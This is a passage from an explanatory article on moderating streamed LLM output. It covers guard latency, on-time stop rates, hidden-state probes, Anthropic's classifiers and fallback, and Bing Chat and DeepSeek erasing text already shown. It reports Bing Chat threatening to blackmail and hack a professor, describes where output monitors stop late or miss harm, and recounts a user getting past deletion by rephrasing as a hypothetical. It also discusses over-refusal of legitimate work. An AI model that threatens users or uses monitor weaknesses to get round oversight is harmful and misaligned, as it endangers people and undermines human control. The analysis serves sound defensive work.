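| Gemma 3, 1B | 3.7 ms | 0.375 | 0.037 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 4.3 ms | 0.439 | 0.043 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4.9 ms | 0.501 | 0.050 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 | 0.48 |
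| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 | 0.76 |

All the ratios are below 1. But if the model wrote 160 tokens a second, the largest guard's ratio would be 1.52, and the researchers' formula from earlier would give one extra token.

That formula covers only a single check, so it leaves out the queue that builds up when the guard is slower than the model, as can happen with SentGuard. After 100 tokens at this speed, the guard would be about a third of a second behind, and 52 unchecked tokens would have been sent. A developer could avoid this by checking several tokens in one step or by using the 3B version, which would be just fast enough to keep up.

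The timings are averages from 100 runs on NVIDIA H100 chips, using ordinary research software. Kavumba and colleagues expect production software to be faster. But a busy guard has to handle many answers at once, which made HaloGuard too slow for the example model. A guard on a different machine also needs time to receive each token and send back its verdict.

Even with a ratio below 1, an unbuffered stream shows the user the token that triggers the flag and everything before it. Holding each token until its check finished would delay the text by less than 10 milliseconds, but would hide only the last token or so of a harmful passage.

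### What "on time" means

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers that Zhao and colleagues had collected. Human annotators had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each answer. A stop counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence, and as late if it came afterwards. The table also shows how often each guard flagged the harmless answers in XSTest, which share many words with dangerous requests.

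| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless XSTest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, Llama 3, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, Gemma 3, 1B | 92.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 5.2% |

The 8B StreamGuard stopped about 753 of the answers on time and missed about 40, compared with 22 fewer stopped on time and 64 missed for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The much smaller Gemma version did nearly as well and takes less than half as long per check.

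An on-time stop can still come after the user has seen harmful text. Suppose the marked sentence has 20 tokens and the guard flags the last one. The stop counts as on time, but without buffering the user has already received the whole sentence, about 15 words. The results don't show how far into the sentence the stops usually came.

A guard that stops too early also gets full credit. In 91% of the test answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so a guard that stopped after two neutral words would count as on time. Every answer in the set is harmful, so a guard that flagged everything immediately would score 100%. The low false alarm rate on XSTest shows that this guard does not flag everything, but as with SentGuard, some early flags may be guesses based on the user's request.

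An earlier measurement has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues report that the first token Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of these answers. But when the marked sentence comes first, even a flag on the opening words counts as a hit. They also removed answers on which the annotators disagreed, which probably left the clearer cases.

The Streaming Content Monitor seems to let more text through than StreamGuard, though the two were tested on different answers. Li and colleagues report that it detected harm after 18% of an answer on average. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within their first 10%, and over 80% within their first 30%. Harmful answers in their data set average more than 400 words, so a user would see about 75 words of a typical one before the monitor detected harm.

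### What a one-sentence buffer would add

If the software held back each sentence until the guard had checked its last token, every on-time stop would keep the whole marked sentence off the screen. StreamGuard stops on time in 92.6% of the test answers. Because the marked sentence usually comes first, users would see no text in at least 84% of the answers.

The user would wait about 0.26 seconds for a first sentence of 20 tokens, instead of 0.01 seconds with unbuffered streaming. The model spends nearly all of that time writing the sentence, since the guard checks earlier tokens while the model writes later ones. Checking every token therefore shortens the wait only slightly compared with SentGuard, which checks once per sentence and takes 36 milliseconds. But it lets the software stop the model partway through a bad sentence and start preparing a refusal sooner.

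The buffer wouldn't help with the 2.5% of answers where StreamGuard was late, because the user would see the marked sentence before the stop. A longer buffer might catch some of these, but none of the 4.9% that the guard missed. Waiting for the whole answer still gives somewhat better verdicts. On the six test sets mentioned earlier, the 8B StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9, about halfway between the token-by-token and whole-answer versions of Qwen3Guard.

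A buffer also lets a system repair an answer instead of ending it. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, which holds 40 tokens at a time. When the guard flags something, CARE goes back to an earlier point and has the model try again, up to five times. On a test set made up mostly of harmful requests, this raised the share of safe answers from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a large Qwen model.

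The repairs made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 0.9 seconds in the running example. Someone asking for help with an email would rarely trigger a repair and would usually wait only for the buffer to fill. Without a buffer, the model could still write a better version, but the user would already have seen the first one.

### Waiting for a second verdict

If a guard wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag a third of harmless 400-token answers at least once. Zhao and colleagues therefore count an answer as flagged only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, a rule they call debouncing. Kavumba and colleagues use the same rule for their output tests.

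Suppose the scores for five successive tokens are 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5. A guard that acts on a single verdict stops at the second token. A guard with debouncing ignores that brief rise and stops at the fifth. If errors were independent, debouncing would reduce the false alarm rate in the example from a third to about 0.04%. In practice the benefit is much smaller, because successive verdicts are based on almost the same text.

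Waiting for the second verdict takes one more token, or 12.5 milliseconds in the example, which is a small delay even without a buffer. With a one-sentence buffer, if the last token of a sentence gets the first unsafe verdict, the software should hold the sentence until the guard has checked the next token. Otherwise it would release the sentence just before the guard confirmed the problem.

Li and colleagues instead stop the answer once it contains k harmful tokens in total, whether or not they are next to each other. As they raised k from 1 to 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

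A total count works less well for long answers because isolated errors add up. A guard that wrongly flagged one token in 200 would make about two errors in a 400-token answer and ten in a 2,000-token answer. With k set to 10, it would almost certainly let the short answer finish but would have roughly an even chance of stopping the long one. Requiring consecutive flags avoids many of these false stops, but it can miss harmful text whose flagged words are spread out.

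### The price of stopping earlier

A more sensitive guard stops harmful answers sooner but also cuts off more harmless ones. Kavumba and colleagues trained one version of StreamGuard on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average. It stopped 95.1% of the harmful answers on time, up from 92.6%, but flagged 6.8% of the harmless XSTest answers, up from 4.5%. Training on the least harmful continuation lowered these rates to 82.5% and 4.1%.

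Going from the average to the worst case adds about two and a half percentage points both to the share of harmful answers stopped on time and to the share of harmless answers interrupted. If 100 in every 100,000 answers are harmful, as in the earlier example, the worst-case version would stop two or three more harmful answers on time and interrupt about 2,300 more harmless ones. In ordinary use, the extra interruptions would probably be much rarer, but they could still easily outweigh the benefit.

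Harmless answers about sensitive subjects are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. An answer about preventing suicide or recognising a scam uses many of the same words as a harmful one, and the sentence that makes its purpose clear may come later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their streaming guard can make more mistakes on ambiguous phrases early in an answer, particularly in languages with little training data. Very small guards may also flag more harmless answers. The smallest StreamGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, flagged 11.6% of the harmless XSTest answers, more than twice as many as the 8B version.

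Li and colleagues found that their monitor also responded to words that can come just before harmful text. In one of their examples, an answer describes poaching as illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and a guide to doing it. Detecting this shift helps the monitor react early, but many harmless answers also contain "However".

With a buffer, the software could hold a doubtful sentence until the guard has checked the next one, as with SentGuard's "uncertain" verdicts. Forecasts like StreamGuard's could help in deciding when to hold text, even if they are too uncertain to justify ending the answer.

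### Reading the writing model's activations

A separate guard has to process text that the writing model has already processed. A probe avoids most of this work by using the writing model's own activations. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, built one into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. (This is a different Li from the one who led the monitor project.)

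Each time the model writes a token, the software copies the activations from one of the model's middle layers and passes them to the probe. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A higher total means the text is more likely to be unsafe. A slightly larger probe with two layers had an F1 of 0.941 on 2,444 test answers, compared with 0.892 for the simplest one.

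These scores measure how well the probe imitates the 8B whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard, which produced the training and test labels. A probe with a perfect score would also copy that guard's mistakes. Li and Xue found their probe less accurate than guard models when they tested against human labels. They recommend it for its speed and low compute use.

One probe check takes less than a millisecond, while the whole-answer guard took about 480 milliseconds to judge each finished answer. The probe also needs 100 to 10,000 times less computing power for moderation than the guards it was compared with. A service without enough computing power to run a second language model on every answer could still run a probe.

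Developers can reduce the computation further by running the probe only every few tokens, but more text then reaches the user between checks. The table shows the effect on the 400-token answer if the probe can recognise the harm from a certain token onwards. It leaves out the time each check takes, which is negligible here.

| Probe runs every | Checks per answer | Most extra tokens, one verdict needed | Most extra tokens, two verdicts needed |
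|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 tokens | 50 | 7 | 15 |
| 40 tokens | 10 | 39 | 79 |

The two-verdict rule adds a delay of one token when the probe runs at every token, but up to 40 when it runs every 40, so a developer who runs the probe less often should reconsider the rule. With chunked release, the interval has less effect on how much harmful text users see, as long as the software checks the end of each chunk before showing it.

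Li and Xue's software offers several alternatives to the two-verdict rule. One adds up how far the scores exceed the threshold, so a single very high score can count as much as several borderline ones. Another uses a counter that falls when the text looks safe, which prevents old errors from accumulating in a long answer. The software can also apply a higher threshold at the start, to avoid false alarms from a model's preliminary reasoning.

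A probe needs the model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use one. A company that rents a model through Azure or Bedrock normally receives only text, so it would have to rely on the provider to install a probe. Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and the Streaming Content Monitor work with any model whose text the developer can read. They also keep working when the developer switches to a different model, whereas a probe has to be retrained for each model.

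A provider can also combine the two kinds of check. According to Li and Xue, Anthropic uses a probe as a first screen because it takes little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Li and Xue's own probe makes the final decision, so there is no larger classifier to run, but also no second check to correct the probe's mistakes.

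## How Claude's answers are cut off partway

Anthropic runs classifiers on its Claude models while they write. When a classifier flags a streamed answer partway through, the stream ends, and the developer's program keeps the text it has already received. For the user, this works as unbuffered streaming with a cutoff. Azure and Bedrock use that design only when a developer asks for it, but Claude uses it for every streamed answer.

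### What the developer receives

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, text arrives as usual until a classifier flags something. The stream then closes with a message containing the stop reason "refusal", a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a one-sentence explanation. In Anthropic's example, the user receives only "Hello.." before the stream closes.

As with a blocked answer on Azure, the request counts as successful, so a monitoring system that tracks error rates will miss the refusal. When Claude itself declines a request, it writes an ordinary text answer instead.

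Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of refusal: cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to make Claude reproduce its private reasoning, and other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. The category can be empty, so developers should check the stop reason instead.

### What the program has to do next

After a refusal, the program has to change the conversation history before continuing, because Claude will keep refusing as long as the flagged turn is in it. Developers can remove the turn, reword it or clear the whole history. Anthropic's sample code clears everything, which is simple, but removing only the last turn is usually better, because a user twenty messages into a project would otherwise lose all the context over one flag.

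Users also need an explanation when an answer stops, perhaps in the middle of a word. In September 2025, Anthropic gave developers neither a category nor a message, so they had to write a notice without knowing which rule the answer had broken. They can now display Anthropic's explanation.

Developers also have to decide what to do with the partial text. The 2025 instructions included no advice on this. By November 2026, Anthropic was telling developers to treat the text as incomplete and discard it.

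The biggest change is that developers can now retry a refused request on another Claude model, which Anthropic calls fallback:

| | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the stop | None | Category and explanation |
| Partial text | No advice | Discard it, unless another model continues the answer |
| Retry | No built-in option | On another Claude model, automatically or by hand |
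| Cost of switching models | No credit | Credit for most models |

Fallback to another model began as advice to developers. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* recommended the smaller Haiku 4.5. Fallback became automatic in June with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model with broader safeguards. At first, developers had to name the replacement model themselves, but by November they could let Anthropic choose it based on the category of refusal.

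### A stream refused before any output

Suppose a student asks Claude Fable 5 how a famous computer worm spread, and a classifier wrongly flags the question before the model writes anything. Without fallback, the program receives an empty answer with the stop reason "refusal", and the student sees only the notice the developer wrote.

With server-side fallback, Anthropic's server sends the same request to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, before it opens the stream. The student sees one complete answer from Opus, but it starts later than usual because the declined attempt also takes time.

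### A stream refused midway

Suppose the classifier flags the answer after 160 tokens. At the running example's speed of 80 tokens a second, the student has received text for two seconds, or about 120 words. Without fallback, the stream ends there, and those words stay on the screen unless the program removes them.

With server-side fallback, the stream stays open. The server inserts a marker showing where the model changed, and Opus continues from the end of the partial text. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives the rule as "Nothing streamed is ever discarded." Opus receives only the visible text, without Fable's private reasoning or any unfinished tool call.

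| When the classifier flags the request | Without fallback | With server-side fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | Empty answer and a refusal | Complete answer from the second model, after a longer wait |
| Midway, streaming on | Partial text and a refusal | Partial text stays, and the second model continues it |
| Midway, streaming off | A refusal in place of a finished answer | Partial text dropped, and the second model starts again |

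The last row shows that Anthropic can replace a flagged opening when the user hasn't seen it. With streaming on, a second model continues the text, so the user doesn't have to start reading again. But if the flag was correct, the harmful passage stays on the screen and the second model continues from it. The main protection then is that the second model is usually less capable and has its own safeguards. If it also declines and the developer hasn't named another model, the user gets a refusal.

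After a fallback, Anthropic sends further requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, if those requests have fallback turned on. This avoids repeated refusals, but one false alarm can leave the student with a weaker model for the rest of the session.

By default, Claude's own apps switch to another model when a request is flagged. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. The help page describes the app re-running the blocked request but doesn't specify what happens to a half-finished answer.

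### Retrying by hand

Developers who write their own retry can also continue the partial text in many cases. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes two extra fields that a refusal can include. One is a code, valid for five minutes, that reduces the price of the retry. The other indicates whether the new model may continue the partial answer or has to start over.

The credit exists because Anthropic stores its processing of a conversation separately for each model. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal input price, while storing it for a new model costs at least 1.25 times the normal price. Switching models in a 20,000-token conversation would therefore cost at least as much as 25,000 ordinary input tokens. The credit refunds the difference between that and the price of 2,000 tokens, which is what the switch would cost if the conversation were already stored for the new model.

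A developer whose answer stops midway still pays for the input and for the output already sent. In June 2026, Anthropic charged nothing for refusals that came before any output. By November it was charging for them in three categories, including biology, to discourage people from testing its safeguards at scale. It chose categories in which it measures few false positives. Biologists may still be charged for legitimate questions, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many of them on subjects such as virology and drug design, and may not count those blocks as false positives.

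### Why the classifier scores each token

The design goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues sought to stop Claude from giving detailed help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. They also required the defence to let answers stream without delaying the first token, which ruled out holding back the whole answer.

One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the output. Language models wrote much of the classifiers' training data from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the stream stops if the estimate passes a cutoff. The classifier can reuse its computation from earlier tokens instead of reprocessing the whole answer each time.

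The researchers designed the training around the fact that the system can't undo a stop. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the cutoff is 0.5. The stream ends at the second token, so the low third score has no effect. During training, the researchers gradually shifted from using each token's own score to using the highest score up to that token, which in this example gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. A mistaken high score in a harmless answer then counted as an error at every later token too.

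The improved system added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate is based on token counts and prices and assumes that the classifiers read finished outputs, so it doesn't measure delay. Most of the added cost came from checking inputs, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in the sample of real traffic behind the estimate, while outputs averaged about 600. Because the input and output classifiers came from the same small Claude model, the output classifier accounts for only about 3% of the added cost, or less than one of the 23.7 percentage points. Scoring the answer as it streamed therefore probably added little to the cost.

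The system refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations than Claude did without it, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, which the researchers had tuned for strictness, refused about 44% of traffic.

### Did the stops come early enough?

Sharma and colleagues also tested how much harmful text got out before the system stopped an answer. They took 10,000 outputs from attempts to obtain chemical weapons information, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. They took each answer that the output classifier had blocked and shortened it to end at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. A language model judged that 117 of these shortened answers were still harmful.

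The system stopped the answer too late in about 1.2% of attempts and didn't block another 3.3% at all. Holding back the full answer could have prevented the 117 late stops, but not the roughly 330 misses. Late stops made up more than 1.2% of the answers that reached the output classifier, because the input classifier had already blocked some attempts.

These figures assume that the stream ends as soon as the classifier flags the text. During testing with outside participants, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (about 96 words) through after a flag. This was enough text that one participant's report at first looked like a complete defeat of the classifiers.

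### How the 2026 version cut the cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the streaming design but changed the classifiers. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the user's request, which improved detection but used 50% more compute. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange as the answer is generated and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

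The researchers ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means recording decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flagged.

| System | Added computation (older system = 100) | Traffic refused |
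|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the older design's rate was only 0.073% in the newer comparison, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

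The refusal rate counts everything the system would have stopped, including any harmful requests, so at most one user request in 2,000 would have been stopped by mistake. This figure is more informative than the test-set rates for SentGuard and StreamGuard, but it applies only to a narrow range of weapons-related content.

Streaming also shaped how the researchers trained the probe. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. If the training labels apply to whole exchanges, ordinary training pushes the probe to rate the opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token a weight

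wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's smoothed score at token t, the sum runs over all the scored tokens, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positive scores mean the text is probably harmful. With τ set to 1, as in their experiments, scores of −4, −4 and 2 give the last token 99.5% of the weight. In a harmful answer, the probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer with the same scores, nearly the whole penalty falls on the false spike.

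The smoothing averages each score over 16 tokens in training, and a similar running average applies in use. This can delay a correct flag. The example model writes 16 tokens, or 12 words, in 0.2 seconds. Waiting for a second verdict from the larger classifier can also delay the flag, and more text may be sent while that classifier checks the output unless the stream pauses.

### Is a broken answer better than a delayed one?

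Cutting answers off makes the most sense when most answers are harmless and the harmful ones must be complete to be useful. In the running example, holding back each full answer would add a total of about 139 hours of waiting for the first words over 100,000 answers. Cutting answers off would interrupt about 50 of them, at the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show how much one missing step can matter in a technical process where every step has to work. They assume a 95% chance of success at a step with full instructions and 5% at a step with almost none. A ten-step process with full instructions then has about a 60% chance of success. If the instructions for one step are missing, the chance falls to about 3%. Real processes are less simple, and people can look for the missing step elsewhere, but this explains why half an answer about making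 a weapon may do much less harm than a whole one. This doesn't apply to a threat or encouragement of self-harm, which can do harm in the first sentence.

The main objection to cutting an answer off partway is that the user already has the opening. Harmless answers also get cut off, probably much more often on Fable than the 0.05% suggests. Bricken and colleagues call Fable's safeguards "deliberately conservative", and Anthropic tells people who use Fable for cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates. The classifiers also check files and search results that Claude reads, so users can lose an answer because of text they didn't write.

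Fallback repairs many of these broken answers, but developers using Anthropic's API have to turn it on for each request. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and secondary agents often send their own requests without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 doesn't support server-side fallback.

A short buffer would reduce how much flagged text readers see. A developer could keep the newest 40 tokens off the screen, which delays the text by only half a second in the example, and delete them if a refusal arrives. This would hide the last 30 words before the stop. The buffer works badly with server-side fallback, because the second model continues from text that the user hasn't seen, so the program would have to show the flagged words or leave a gap. Developers who want a clean replacement can turn streaming off, but users then have to wait for the complete answer.

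## How DeepSeek and Bing Chat removed answers already on screen

Bing Chat in February 2023 and DeepSeek's app in January 2025 streamed answers without buffering, then erased text already on the screen and showed a stock message instead. In both cases, users saw enough of the erased text to tell the public what it contained. By contrast, when a classifier stops Claude partway, the opening of the answer stays on the screen.

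### Bing Chat in February 2023

In February 2023, Bing Chat, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, was open only to a small group of testers. *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a New York Times column (Roose, 2023), describes a two-hour conversation with it on February 14. Roose asked what destructive acts might appeal to its "shadow self", a term for the hidden dark side of a personality. The chatbot wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. Then the list vanished, and a message appeared that began "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic."

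The same thing happened when the chatbot listed more extreme acts, such as making a deadly virus, and when it explained how it would talk bank employees into handing over customer data. The wording of the stock message varied slightly.

Roose's transcript has only short summaries in place of these answers, so nobody can measure their length. He writes that one message disappeared immediately after the chatbot typed it, and he told the chatbot that it had deleted another before finishing. He still had time to read and remember several items from each list.

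A reporter for Tom's Hardware asked Bing Chat what it would like to do to a student who had exposed its weaknesses. It erased provocative comments before they had fully appeared, too quickly for a screenshot, but the reporter caught something like "I'll make him regret it". According to TIME, the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and more to Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, before deleting its messages. Lazar was recording his screen and posted the recording on Twitter. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database quotes the replacement message, which is identical to the first one Roose received.

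Microsoft commented publicly on why the chatbot wrote such things, but not on how the app removed them. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that the length of the conversation might have contributed. A Microsoft spokesman says in The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

Within days, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, according to the announcement quoted in *AI Roundup 003* (2023). Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* reports that the chatbot also stopped responding after messages that mentioned "feelings" or its internal name, Sydney. These limits would have prevented Roose's conversation, but they don't show that Microsoft stopped removing text. The reports date from 2023, so they don't show how Microsoft's current assistant,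 Copilot, treats a flagged answer.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose app reached first place in Apple's App Store in late January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to describe the 1989 massacre, then replaced the answer with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It also removed several paragraphs about the treatment of the Uyghur minority this way.

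PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) quotes one answer that DeepSeek erased. Asked which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks, DeepSeek named "Tank Man" and had got as far as "It was taken on June 5, 1989, during the Tiananmen" when the stock message replaced the answer. The erased text was 25 words long, which takes about six seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The picture's name came near the beginning, so even someone who read only half the text had the answer.

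Other answers stayed on screen longer before DeepSeek removed them. *DeepSeek's A.I. Chatbot Awkwardly Navigates China's Censors* (2025) reports that DeepSeek answered a reporter's question about China's Covid lockdowns with a broad survey of public opinion and protests, then erased it just as it finished. In Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, the stock message quickly replaced a complete answer. When the reporters asked again in a new window, they got a full answer that stayed.

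NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* describes how DeepSeek removed a long answer about the Great Firewall, China's system of internet controls. The app also removed a friendly greeting to a user's Taiwanese friend. None of these reports gives the number of seconds before removal.

DeepSeek didn't immediately reply to NBC News. CNN's *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship* (2025) also mentions a request for comment but no response. A Chinese Embassy spokesman told NBC News that China, like other governments, regulates AI by law, but that statement doesn't explain how the removal worked.

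The removals continued for at least several months. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, written no earlier than July 2025, describes a list of Chinese Nobel laureates that vanished as soon as "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name, appeared. DeepSeek may have changed the app since then.

### How the page learns to erase an answer

The reporters saw text disappear but had to infer the cause. A language model can only add tokens to what it has written, so some other software must have erased the text. NBC News found no sign of similar censorship when the DeepSeek model ran on a user's own computer, which is consistent with a separate filter in the company's app and website.

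The chatbots' own explanations are poor evidence. Bing Chat first told Roose that it had stopped because it felt uncomfortable, then gave him what appear to be invented names of Microsoft employees, and later described a system that monitored its output.

For DeepSeek, there is better evidence from the messages between the server and the user's browser. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, decrypted this traffic for five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They put 80 sensitive questions to each service in English and in both forms of written Chinese, and repeated every test five times. When DeepSeek removed an answer, the sequence was as follows:

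1. The server sent the answer in small pieces, and the page could display them as they arrived.
2. A normal answer ended with the finish reason "stop". When the filter flagged the answer, the server sent "content_filter" instead.
3. The page removed the text and showed an error message.

The signal usually came late, as the blocked answers that DeepSeek sent were on average nearly as long as its complete ones. The filter may have been slow or run only occasionally, or the offending words may have tended to come late in the answer. The traffic doesn't show whether the filter was a list of words, a classifier or a second model. An answer that vanishes at "Liu" suggests a list of words, but one example isn't enough to be sure.

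DeepSeek blocked 230 of the 1,200 tests, and in about 143 of those it had already started sending the answer. It blocked the others earlier, after the question or after a web search.

Blocks on answers were much less consistent than blocks on questions. Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 questions that led to a blocked answer did so in all five runs. A filter with fixed rules could produce this inconsistency, because a model can write a different answer each time and the filter may flag one and pass the next. This could be why Ars Technica's second attempt succeeded.

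These tests are strong evidence of how DeepSeek's website worked in March, but weaker evidence of how it removed answers in January, because Ablove and colleagues tested the V3 model, while Fortune and Ars Technica used R1, and DeepSeek changed its service between those months. None of the Bing Chat reports includes this kind of traffic, so Bing Chat's mechanism is inferred from what users saw.

### How much a reader can read first

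Suppose the check runs only at the end of the 400-token answer and takes 0.1 seconds. The model finishes writing after five seconds, and the page erases the whole answer at 5.1 seconds. Someone reading 240 words a minute has read about 20 of the 300 words by then. If the model wrote only 20 tokens a second, the answer would take 20 seconds to appear, and the same person would have read about 80 words. A slower model makes removal less effective, even if the check is just as fast.

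### A patent that combines both kinds of check

Software can also check text before and after showing it. The business software company Salesforce owns US patent 12,556,503, granted in February 2026, on one such system. Lin's *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering* (2026) describes several checks, each with its own buffer. A check for profanity might need five tokens, and a check for factual errors might need 20.

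The system records which checks have evaluated each token and releases a token only after it passes every check assigned to run before display, so the slowest of these checks determines the delay. If both checks ran before display and each took 0.1 seconds, the example user would see the first text after 0.35 seconds. Moving the factual check to after display would cut this to 0.16 seconds, but up to about 28 tokens could reach the user before the check flagged a problem.

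Lin illustrates removal with three tokens and a later check that needs two at a time:

| Step | On the screen | What the later check does |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 arrives | Token 1 | Waits for another token |
| Token 2 arrives | Tokens 1 and 2 | Judges the pair and flags it |
| The page removes the pair | Nothing | Starts a new buffer |
| Token 3 arrives | Token 3 | Waits for another token |

The user ends up with a fragment that may make no sense on its own. The check in this example also never examines tokens 2 and 3 together, so it could miss a problem that spans them. Lin's system therefore makes a final check of the whole answer, then shows a revised version if necessary. During the final check, it can display a progress bar, grey out buttons or disable copy and paste. But by then the user has had several seconds to copy the text, and could still photograph the screen.

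In the patent, users or organizations can choose which checks run before display. A user who can't tolerate hate speech but doesn't mind profanity might have hate speech checked before display and profanity afterwards. Users can also add their own topics, such as film spoilers, which should be checked before display because a glimpse is enough to give away the plot.

The patent includes no measurements, and it isn't evidence that Salesforce sells such a system or that Microsoft or DeepSeek used one.

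### What removal can't reach

Removing text from the page leaves other copies untouched:

- **Memory.** Roose published the gist of answers that Bing Chat had erased.
- **Screenshots and recordings.** Lazar kept the threat, and Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a Reddit user's recording of an answer that DeepSeek removed.
- **Copied text.** A user may have already pasted a passage into a document or a message.
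- **Data on the user's device.** Ablove and colleagues recovered nearly complete answers from the traffic. When DeepSeek blocked a question after a web search, the links it had found had also reached the browser.
- **Logs.** A developer or employer may have stored the stream as it arrived.
- **Actions.** A program may have read the text aloud, sent it in an email or run it as a command. A person may also act on it, and tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* gives the example of a wrong medical claim.

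The company that runs the chat page can at least make sure the page removes the answer when it receives the signal. When a developer builds the page, as with Azure's asynchronous mode, removal also depends on the developer's code.

### Is it better to erase the text?

Removing an answer after it appears keeps the stream fast and, unlike a cutoff, leaves no partial answer in a conversation the user may reread or show to someone else. This helps with insults and invented facts, which can do more harm the longer they stay on screen. It helps much less with weapon instructions, because a user who wants them can record the stream.

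Removing an answer that is already on screen attracts attention to it. In his next message, Roose asked the chatbot to show him the deleted list. It refused, but he rephrased the question as a hypothetical and got a similar list that stayed on the screen. An immediate refusal might have made him curious too, but he wouldn't have known there was an answer to recover.

A false alarm can also remove a finished answer that the user is halfway through reading. If the removed text was a threat, the recipient loses evidence of it. Without the recording, Lazar would have had only his own account of what the chatbot wrote. A product could preserve the evidence by storing the removed text for use in a complaint, without showing it on the page again.

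The replacement message could also be more honest. Bing Chat claimed not to know how to discuss a topic it had just discussed, and DeepSeek's message gave only its "current scope" as a reason. tianpan.co recommends removing only the offending passage and telling the user about the removal. In one test by Ablove and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen replaced an answer with a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. The warning is still vague, but it shows the user that a filter acted.

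### The same mechanism under different rules

Microsoft's filter removed threats and talk of making a virus, while DeepSeek's removed accounts of a massacre. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security. Someone who thinks it is reasonable to remove threats but wrong to remove accounts of a massacre can still judge both displays by how much text reached the user and what the user learned about the removal.

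The law doesn't dictate what appears on screen either. Ablove and colleagues also tested other Chinese services. ByteDance's Doubao usually left the partial answer on screen and ended it with a refusal. Baidu's service sent the whole answer but showed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. Baidu and Qwen sometimes left a sensitive answer on screen and added a warning.

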